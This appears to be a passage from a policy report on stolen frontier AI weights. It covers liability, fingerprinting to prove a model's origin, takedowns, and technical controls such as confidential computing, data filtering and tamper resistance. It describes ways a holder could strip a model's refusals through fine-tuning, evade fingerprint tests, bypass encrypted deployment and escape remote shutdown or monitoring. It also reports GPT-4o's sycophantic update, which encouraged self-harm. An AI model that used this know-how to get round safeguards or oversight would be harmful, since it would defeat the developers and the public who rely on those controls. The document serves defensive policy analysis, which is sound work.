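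C isn't liable under the directive for merely running the model at home. An activist who published the weights for free usually wouldn't be liable either, for the same reason as under the AI Act. Victims could still bring negligence claims under national law, including against A for weak security. The European Commission proposed common rules to make such claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew them in 2025.

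### How nuclear law treats stolen material

Nuclear law keeps the authorised operator liable after a theft, even if the thief is missing or penniless. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the operator of an installation is liable for incidents involving nuclear material "coming from or originating in" it. Liability passes to another operator only through a written contract or, without one, when that operator takes charge of the material. A thief isn't an operator, because an operator is someone a state has designated or recognised as one.

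The convention's time limits confirm that theft doesn't end the operator's liability. For stolen, lost or abandoned material, the period for bringing claims starts on the date of the nuclear incident and ends no later than 20 years after the theft or loss. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless. The operator is exempt from liability for damage caused by armed conflict and, unless national law provides otherwise, by exceptional natural disasters, but there is no exemption for theft.

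In return, a country may cap the amount the operator has to pay. The operator must have insurance or other financial security up to that amount. If the insurance or security isn't enough to pay the claims, the state makes up the difference, up to the cap. Victims generally cannot sue anyone else. The operator can recover what it paid from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage, but usually not from somebody who was only careless.

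Copying these rules for AI would make A liable for the harm that B's copy causes, however good A's security was. The best reason to do this is that victims would be more likely to get paid. B may have spent its money or hidden it abroad, which would make a court order against it worth little. Under ordinary negligence law, many American states would also make A pay only for its own share of the blame, leaving the victim to collect the rest from B. A can buy insurance in advance, and an insurer might require better security before offering a policy.

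But the nuclear rules would need major changes:

- The protection for everyone except the operator would be a gift to B. B chose to remove the refusals and sell access, and victims should be able to sue it as well as A. A should also be able to recover from B without proving that B wanted anyone to get hurt.
- A thief can copy weights but not uranium, so A might have to pay for thousands of separate attacks. An insurer would want a cap on the total as well as on each incident.
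- It may be impossible to tell which model an attacker used. Strict liability would also increase A's incentive to avoid finding out, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to it.
- Liability has to end at some point. Twenty years is a long time in AI, and a stolen model may add little danger once free models can do the same things.

A cap would also leave most of the harm from a very large disaster uncompensated. Removing the cap wouldn't solve this. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to be careful. A legislature could instead require A to carry insurance for physical harm from a stolen copy and pay any remaining claims from a public fund, financed by a levy on all frontier developers. Victims could then claim compensation even if B had disappeared, and A and the fund could seek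 repayment from B. The main drawback is that careful developers would pay for thefts they could not have prevented.

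## Enforcement: finding the holder, proving the origin, stopping the use

A court can order Firm B to delete Developer A's model only after someone has found B and shown that its weights came from A. B has reason to make both difficult, so it keeps the weights on private servers, and outsiders see only a website that sells the model's answers. No court appears to have ruled on technical evidence that one AI model derives from another's stolen weights, so the conclusions below about proof rest on general rules of evidence.

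### Noticing the copy

If a thief posts A's files unchanged, A can recognise them almost at once by comparing hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check misses a model that somebody has fine-tuned or compressed.

B doesn't post anything. A might hear about B from a customer, a former employee of B or an intelligence agency, or might notice a small company selling a model far better than it could have afforded to train. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI emergencies, recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise a serious report. It also suggests that analysts look for sudden large purchases of AI hardware.

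Once A suspects B, it can open an account and question the model like any other customer.

### Comparing the weights

Fingerprinting tests show whether a suspect model derives from a particular original. The strongest evidence comes from comparing the two sets of weights, which A can do only after a court or the police obtain B's files.

Training starts from random numbers, which leave traces that later training doesn't fully erase. Each layer of a model contains thousands of internal units, each with its own row of weights, and the random start largely determines which unit ends up doing what. An expert can match each unit in A's model with the most similar unit in B's. If B's model came from A's, most units will match the unit in the same position, but if B's model was trained separately, the matches will be in no particular order.

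Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test that produces a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 published models with the same structure as Meta's Llama 2, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's training budget. B's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power that A used, so it probably wouldn't hide the match.

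B could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that lines the units up again before comparing them. Its scores were almost zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained entire layers from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, so a cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred. That is too many for an accusation of theft, but a court could require a much stricter cut-off and still identify the related models.

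*SELF* (2025) describes a method that compares summaries of two models' weights, based on singular values and eigenvalues. It calculates a distance between the models, and a distance below 24 indicates a common origin. Six fine-tuned versions of a small Llama 2 model all had distances below 13 from the original, while two older methods missed some of them. The method also recognised models made by merging the weights of several others.

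B could also escape, at greater expense, by distilling A's model into a new one and deleting the stolen files. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent because it is trained from its own random initialization. B would then no longer hold A's weights, but it would still be liable for having used them.

### Testing the answers

A has to persuade a judge before it can inspect B's files, and its only evidence may be the answers that B's service gives.

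A developer can prepare to prove a model's origin before any theft. Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret passphrase, which the developer can later type into a suspect model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general method. The developer adds pairs of secret prompts and unusual responses to the training data, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same responses. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 100 chance of giving each expected response, four matches would happen by luck once in 100 million attempts, assuming the matches are independent.

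A needs many of these prompts because B could record and block each one A uses. The same paper reports adding 24,576 pairs to a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse.

If A planted no identifying mark in its model, it can look for distinctive behavior the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a method that uses the developer's full access to its own model to find questions whose answers help identify it. The method then needs only short text answers from the suspect model.

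*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data as evidence of a model's origin. Models tend to retain data from late in training better than data from early in training. If B's model also retains A's later training data better, it probably descends from A's model. The paper reports tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, with up to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would produce a result that strong at most about once in 100 million tries.

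This test is expensive because it needs either a large number of answers from the suspect or a set of retrained comparison models. A would also have to show an outside verifier at least part of its training data, which a company facing copyright lawsuits may be reluctant to do.

B may have changed the model in ways that weaken the evidence. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four changes a fingerprint should survive: fine-tuning, storing the weights less precisely, removing parts of the model and merging it with another.

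### What a court needs beyond a match

American federal courts admit expert evidence only if the method behind it is reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a judge can consider whether other experts have tested and reviewed the method, its error rate and whether the field accepts it. Published error rates for fingerprinting come mostly from open models much smaller than A's. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image and video models, lists standardised evaluation and explainable evidence as open problems.

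A could use B's answers to win an order for access to the weights, and a neutral expert could then compare the two models. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for image models that assumes a judge or court has full access to both. The developer keeps some of its training images secret. The expert checks whether the suspect model reconstructs those images unusually well, and compares it with unrelated public models. Both checks must give a result that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

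If B deliberately destroys its files to prevent the comparison, an American court can tell the jury to assume that the files would have hurt B's case.

A match shows that two models are related, but it doesn't show who copied whom or whether anyone stole anything. When Zhu and colleagues tested miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral, they confirmed that it derived from Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on, so the match with Meta's model was no evidence that anyone had stolen from Meta. A would need other evidence too:

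- Dated records showing that A had the model first. A could deposit a hash of the weights with an outside party when training ends.
- Proof that A chose its secret prompts before the dispute. A developer that searches long enough afterwards might find questions that two unrelated models happen to answer alike.
- Evidence that A never licensed B, and preferably an account of how the weights left A's servers.
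- Evidence of what B knew, such as messages to the seller or a suspiciously low price.

The last item matters most in a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is higher.

### Naming the company behind the website

A may be able to prove that a website runs its model without knowing who owns the website. In the United States, A can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to demand records from companies that may have the owner's name, such as the site's domain registrar, cloud company and payment processor. English courts can make similar orders against third parties under the rule in *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973).

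These records help only if somebody checked them. B could have registered through a shell company or with false documents, and tracing the money may then take a criminal investigation and help from foreign police.

### Hosting sites and takedown notices

If A's weights appear on a public site, a takedown notice is the quickest remedy. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. If the uploader objects, the host normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues.

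After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository that helped people download the weights. Meta's agent had reviewed some of the repository's copies and said that most or all of them also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also warned users against uploading the weights.

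The notice removed hundreds of pages in one step, but users had also shared LLaMA's files directly with each other, with no central host to notify. In June, two US senators wrote that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

American copyright probably doesn't protect A's weights. A has a stronger trade secret claim, but American trade secret law has no notice system. Hosts can also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many civil claims over what users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act, by its own terms, isn't an intellectual property law for this purpose. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed a trade secret claim against a website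 for this reason. A host that ignored A's letter might therefore face no civil liability.

EU law gives A more help. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept notices about any illegal content, which can include stolen trade secrets. A host that learns of such content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability.

Hugging Face is the most likely place for a leaked model to appear. Under its rules, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the site reviews takedown notices, informs the uploader and disables the files if the notice is valid. The uploader can challenge the decision. Hugging Face's public archive, *takedown-notices*, includes a notice from NovelAI dated November 2022, the month after hackers leaked that company's image model.

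Hugging Face can also remove a model because it is dangerous, whoever owns it. Its rules ban content designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and ConductAtlas notes that the company can suspend accounts for violations. But its record of removing such models in 2026 is weak. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards.

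In early October Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive cyber operations. But 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site. One supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A security expert quoted in the report accepts that such models also help defenders investigate software flaws.

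The site has had similar trouble with tools for making fake nude images. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many still online in June, after Hugging Face had removed others in response to earlier investigations. Some of these tools run on Spaces, Hugging Face's own service. The non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

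Most of these models probably derive from weights that developers published lawfully. They still make A's job harder, because a stolen model without refusals would look much like thousands of others. Hugging Face could compare new uploads with fingerprints that developers supply, but no law appears to require this.

### How much hardware B needs

B never publishes the weights, so it doesn't need Hugging Face, but it needs a lot of computing power. The estimates below assume, as before, that A's model has one trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token.

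At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so B needs at least 13 chips to hold the model. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold it and leave room for customers' conversations.

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or two trillion in total. An H100 can perform roughly 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second. If B achieves a fifth of that, each chip handles 200 tokens per second. Suppose each customer's prompts and answers total 500,000 tokens per day, and B has twice the capacity that average demand requires, to handle busy periods. With 1,000 customers, B needs about 60 chips, or 64 if it adds them in groups of 16.

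| Use | H100 chips | Yearly rent at $2.50 per chip-hour | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C runs a small model (8 billion parameters) at home | None | None | The download site, but only before C has the files |
| A private group runs one copy of A's model | 16 | $350,000 | A cloud company, if the group rents |
| B serves 1,000 customers | 64 | $1.4 million | Cloud and payment companies |
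| B serves 10,000 customers | About 600 | $13 million | Cloud and payment companies |

These figures are rough. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which can reduce the computing power needed severalfold but doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights. B would also need fewer chips if they were newer.

If the leaked model is small, Person C can run it without a cloud account and without paying anyone. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A's trillion-parameter model would still take up 500 gigabytes after the same compression, which is more memory than almost any home computer has.

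Pressure on intermediaries can therefore work against B's business but not against C's laptop. A private group with 16 chips is the most worrying case. It could buy two servers and run them in an office, and it might want to use the model for an attack rather than sell it.

### Cloud and payment companies

A cloud company usually can't tell which model a customer is running, but it can suspend an account after a warning. A court order against B may force it to do so, because American injunctions also bind anyone who has notice of the order and acts in concert with the defendant. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal court in New York applied this rule to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had continued to serve a music piracy site.

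US cloud companies have no general duty to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. It does not appear to have finalised the rule by early December 2026. Even if it did, the identity checks would not apply to B if B were American, and the reports would cover training, whereas B mostly runs an existing model.

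The November 2026 chip rule probably wouldn't help either, because B would need fewer chips than the rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100s, even with 10,000 customers.

Payment companies have more experience checking customers, because money laundering law requires banks to do so. Since 2016, US prosecutors have been able to bring money laundering charges over the proceeds of trade secret theft. A payment company that knew the source of B's income and kept processing it could therefore be prosecuted.

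Payment companies can also act without a court order. In 2025 their pressure led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, so the ban didn't take them out of circulation. B depends on its income, so losing card payments would hurt it more than losing one website. It could switch to cryptocurrency, but many ordinary business customers would probably leave.

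### Foreign companies and states

If B is a foreign company with no assets in the United States, A might win an American judgment and collect nothing. A could still use the judgment against B's American cloud, domain and payment providers. If B runs its service entirely through companies in a country that won't cooperate, A needs help from its own government.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, directs the president to sanction foreign people and companies involved in major thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. It covers those who knowingly benefited from a theft, so it could apply to B if B is foreign, even though somebody else broke into A's servers. H.R. 8283 would add sanctions aimed mainly at distillation. Neither measure would stop B from running the model elsewhere.

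A state agency is even harder to sue because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from most civil claims in American courts. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed claims that Qatar had hacked an American businessman's computers and misused his trade secrets. The act's exception for commercial activity might apply if a state sold access to A's model, but probably not if an intelligence service used the model for spying.

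A private contractor has less protection from lawsuits than the foreign government it works for. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an Israeli spyware company could not claim foreign state immunity on the ground that its customers were governments.

Prosecutors can charge the people who carried out a theft but may never get them to court. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial.

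### Government plans for a major theft

Wasil and colleagues imagine a developer that has stopped work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. This could lead to attacks on other countries or to an AI system that nobody can control.

They conclude that the US government would have few options once the weights had spread, and that it might need an agreement with everyone who held a copy. They therefore focus mostly on prevention. Before the theft, the government could order a security lockdown of the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations. It could also move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory.

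They also propose an AI emergency unit, written plans, regular drills and a clear division of work among agencies. Their proposals are much less specific about what officials should do in the weeks after a theft.

When Wasil and colleagues were writing, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI still required developers of certain powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, called for the government's cyber incident playbooks to take account of AI systems. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a plan for recovering or disabling stolen frontier weights.

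The FBI might be able to delete stolen weights remotely. In January 2025 it announced that, with court approval, it had remotely deleted Chinese malware from more than 4,000 computers in the United States. A judge might authorise a similar operation against B's servers, although the owners of those 4,000 computers were victims who presumably wanted the malware gone. Deleting files on a server abroad could violate another country's sovereignty, and no remote operation can reach a copy on a disconnected drive.

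## Technical controls that still work on a stolen copy

Developer A's account checks and filters run on A's servers, so anything that still restrains Firm B must be part of the stolen files or the hardware that runs them. A can encrypt the weights to prevent a thief from running them, or train the model to be less dangerous if a thief does run it.

### Encrypting the weights

Encryption turns the weights into data that nobody can use without a secret key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting them in storage and while they move between machines. If B buys only the encrypted file, it cannot run the model.

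A model can't answer questions while its weights are encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the computation needs the actual numbers, so the weights must be decrypted first. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights are then readable in memory, where an intruder with enough control of the machine can copy them.

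Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by calculating with numbers that stay encrypted. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. A's model has one trillion, at least ten thousand times as many.

### Releasing the key only to protected hardware

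The practical alternative is confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The hardware stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading that area's memory. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the model starts in five steps:

1. A stores the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
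2. A small loading program starts inside the protected area. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs a report containing it.
3. The program sends this report to the key server, along with a temporary public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and confirms that A has approved the program. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it, and sends it back.
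5. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model.

A also has to trust the chip maker. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each of the company's chips signs reports with a private key fused into it during manufacture. NVIDIA's online service then compares each report with a record of what an unmodified system should look like. The check typically happens once, when the system starts.

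The report proves which program is running on genuine hardware, but not who owns the machine. In this design the loading program contains no secrets, so B could copy it along with the encrypted file and run both on its own protected chips, and the resulting report would look correct. A's key server therefore also needs to check who is requesting the key. Otherwise B could use A's model, although B still couldn't read the weights or remove the model's refusals.

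### Which thefts encryption stops

| What the thief gets | Can B run the model? |
|---|---|
| The encrypted file without the key | No |
| The encrypted file and control of the key server | Yes |
| A readable copy left over from training | Yes |
| Weights copied from an ordinary server's memory | Yes |
| The encrypted file and access to a protected server | Only if the hardware or the approved program has a flaw |

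A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker could then authorise themselves to decrypt the weights by editing the rules for releasing the key. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline until the service needs it.

Unencrypted copies elsewhere also defeat the system. If A trains its model on ordinary machines, the weights exist unencrypted before they reach the protected hardware, and a thief might find a copy in a forgotten backup. A can destroy those copies after encrypting the model, or train the model inside protected hardware too.

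Someone with physical access to a server may not need an administrator's account. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys could forge the report that the key server relies on.

RAND's 2024 study strongly recommends confidential computing, including protection against physical attacks, for models that need level 4 or 5 on its five-level security scale. The Financial Times report described earlier put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

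### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared an eight-chip server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a well-configured model produced answers 1–3% more slowly, poorly configured ones produced them 30–40% more slowly, and training slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

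The chips calculate just as fast in protected mode, so the delay comes from encrypting what passes between them. Each instruction the main processor sent to an AI chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulation where the processor sent 181 instructions for every step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Sending the instructions as one package reduced this to 1.04 times.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, an earlier study by Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), found losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, with smaller losses when the chips processed more text at once. At a 3% loss, a service that needs 10,000 chips would need about 310 more. That is expensive, but probably reasonable for protecting a model that cost $2 billion to train.

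### Tying a model to particular chips

A can also restrict its model to particular chips, which would stop B from using A's loading program on B's own hardware. The key server would keep a list of approved chips and give the key only to those chips. This should add little delay, since the server checks the list only when the model starts.

Phones and other small devices need a different design because the model runs outside the developer's data centre. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes TZ-LLM, which decrypts each layer of a model inside the device's protected zone when that layer is needed. According to the survey, this prevents someone from copying the weights out of the device's memory and adds minimal delay.

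Casper and colleagues doubt that chip locks will be useful beyond niche applications, because the locks require specialised hardware that smaller developers may not be able to afford. The lock also applies only to the encrypted file, so a copy of the decrypted weights will run on any suitable chip.

Another option is to keep part of the model on A's servers. A licensed operator would receive only some of the layers, and anyone who stole its copy would have an incomplete model. But the two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the answers. Casper and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a missing part if it is small, and that researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

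### What companies had deployed by 2026

The hardware is already on sale. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on its last three generations of AI chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Protected Blackwell servers can combine up to eight chips, and eight Blackwell B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for A's model at one byte per parameter. VentureBeat reports that a Rubin system announced in January 2026 extends the protection to a rack of 72 chips.

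Several developers use or offer this hardware for models that run on other companies' machines. NVIDIA says SpaceXAI and Dell use it to protect model weights on customers' premises. IT-Online reports that Google has announced a similar arrangement for Gemini. Cohere sells a protected service called Model Vault Encrypted, described in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. CoreWeave, a cloud company, plans to offer protected Rubin servers but had not deployed them when it announced the plan.

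It is less clear how far frontier developers protect the servers that run their main services. Anthropic wrote in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) that it was building a confidential inference system but was "still early in this work". Some of its chips didn't fully support confidential computing, and it relied on its cloud providers for physical security.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

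If B has a readable copy of the weights, encryption has already failed. But the copy may be less useful for an attack if the model never learned the relevant facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of the models, they removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched for suspicious words, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed some of the documents the program flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. That share could be lower for a larger model, because the work of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

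The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. They also did about as well as unfiltered models on tests of general knowledge and reasoning outside biology.

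B could do much more than this. Training A's trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of B's fine-tuning budget. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The biology texts and test questions they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. B could afford that, since its fine-tuning cost about $33 million. But those texts are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information, and collecting the dangerous information itself might require experts who are unwilling to help.

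Another weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could answer correctly when the researchers included a relevant scientific passage with each question. A customer of B's who already had the right documents could supply them in the same way. The researchers point out that such a person could also read the documents without the model, so the model may add little. It might help more if it can explain a paper that the customer doesn't understand.

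Results for other models and subjects have been mixed. Lee and colleagues found that filtering worked on models of up to 500 million parameters, though their fine-tuning test lasted only 500 steps. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They also say it is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with the skills needed to defend a network. So a filter for biology might do nothing to prevent the hospital attack in the earlier example.

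Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with harmful and toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request.

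### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make a finished model's safety behaviour harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing of dangerous topics becomes scrambled, while leaving its processing of other topics alone. O'Brien and colleagues compared this with filtering:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
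|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on related biology texts | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner | Held |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning and supplying a passage | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Circuit breaking had only small effects on the models' general abilities. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a holder might remove the protection without meaning to.

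Other methods have similar problems. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

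These safeguards therefore restrain Person C much better than they restrain Person B, who has a large budget and can profit from removing the refusals. C has no wish to remove them and may never fine-tune the model.

### Why A can't switch off or monitor B's copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to recall those copies.

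A stolen copy is just as hard to recall. The weights contain no program that reports to A or waits for a signal to stop. A might put such features in the software that runs the model, but B can use other software or disconnect the machine from the internet. A could train the model to work only after receiving a regular code, but B could remove that trained behaviour too.

Protected hardware can make it possible to shut down a model remotely, as long as nobody has a readable copy. Suppose A gives a hospital company an encrypted model to run on the company's own machines, and the company keeps using it after the licence ends. A can refuse to release the key the next time the model starts. If the system checks only at start-up, the model will keep running until it is restarted, so A would have to require regular renewal to stop it sooner.

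Monitoring could work in a similar way. Anthropic has suggested that its loading program might eventually require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. A licensed operator with an encrypted copy could not then switch the classifier off. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* compares protected hardware with a purely mathematical way of proving which model produced an answer, and says the mathematical method slows the model by several orders of magnitude. At a thousand times slower, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours.

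A chip maker could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. This could stop B even if B had readable weights, because the control would work whatever model the chip was running. But somebody would first have to find out which chips B was using, and B could look for older chips without the control.

Protected hardware can also help B hide. If B rents protected servers, the cloud company can't inspect the model running on them, even after a complaint from A. The company could still shut the servers down, since the operator of the machines controls whether the service runs, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*. But A would have to persuade the company with other evidence, such as fingerprinting tests on the model's answers.

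### Controls don't depend on a legal duty

A built-in control affects B, C and a foreign intelligence agency whether or not any safety law binds them. For instance, A's licence doesn't oblige B to keep the model's refusals, but if the model lacks certain dangerous knowledge, B must spend time and money to add it.

Section 1201 of the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it binds people who never agreed to a licence. Its wording probably wouldn't protect A's encrypted weights, because American copyright probably doesn't cover weights. Even if copyright did cover them, removing the model's refusals would be harder to describe as bypassing an access control than decrypting the weights would be, since B can already read and run the whole model.

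### The burden on licensed operators and researchers

The main objection to built-in controls is that they also restrain people who are entitled to use the model. In one of NVIDIA's designs, the developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights" even when the model runs on a customer's own machines. The hospital company could use the model but couldn't examine its weights for hidden faults, and it could fine-tune the model only if A's software allowed it. It would also lose the model if A went bankrupt and switched off its key server.

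These controls would hinder researchers too. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1's weights with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and a chip lock could have prevented much of that work. Filtering also removes useful knowledge. For example, one test question from O'Brien and colleagues is about which virus efficiently carries genes into cells, which a gene therapy researcher needs to know.

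The objection to encryption is weaker for a model like A's, because A never intended to publish the weights and outside researchers wouldn't have had a copy anyway. A could also approve a researcher's testing program and give it the key, as it does for its own service. A would then be choosing who may look for its model's faults, but a law requiring developers to admit qualified outside testers would reduce that problem.

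Filtering affects everyone who uses the model, but a developer can restore some of the removed knowledge for trusted users. Filtered models can still use information supplied with a question, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give these users access to a separate database of sensitive material. A gene therapy laboratory could use the database through A's service, but B's copy of the model would not include it. The developer would have to protect the database as carefully as the weights, because a thief who took both would have the missing knowledge.
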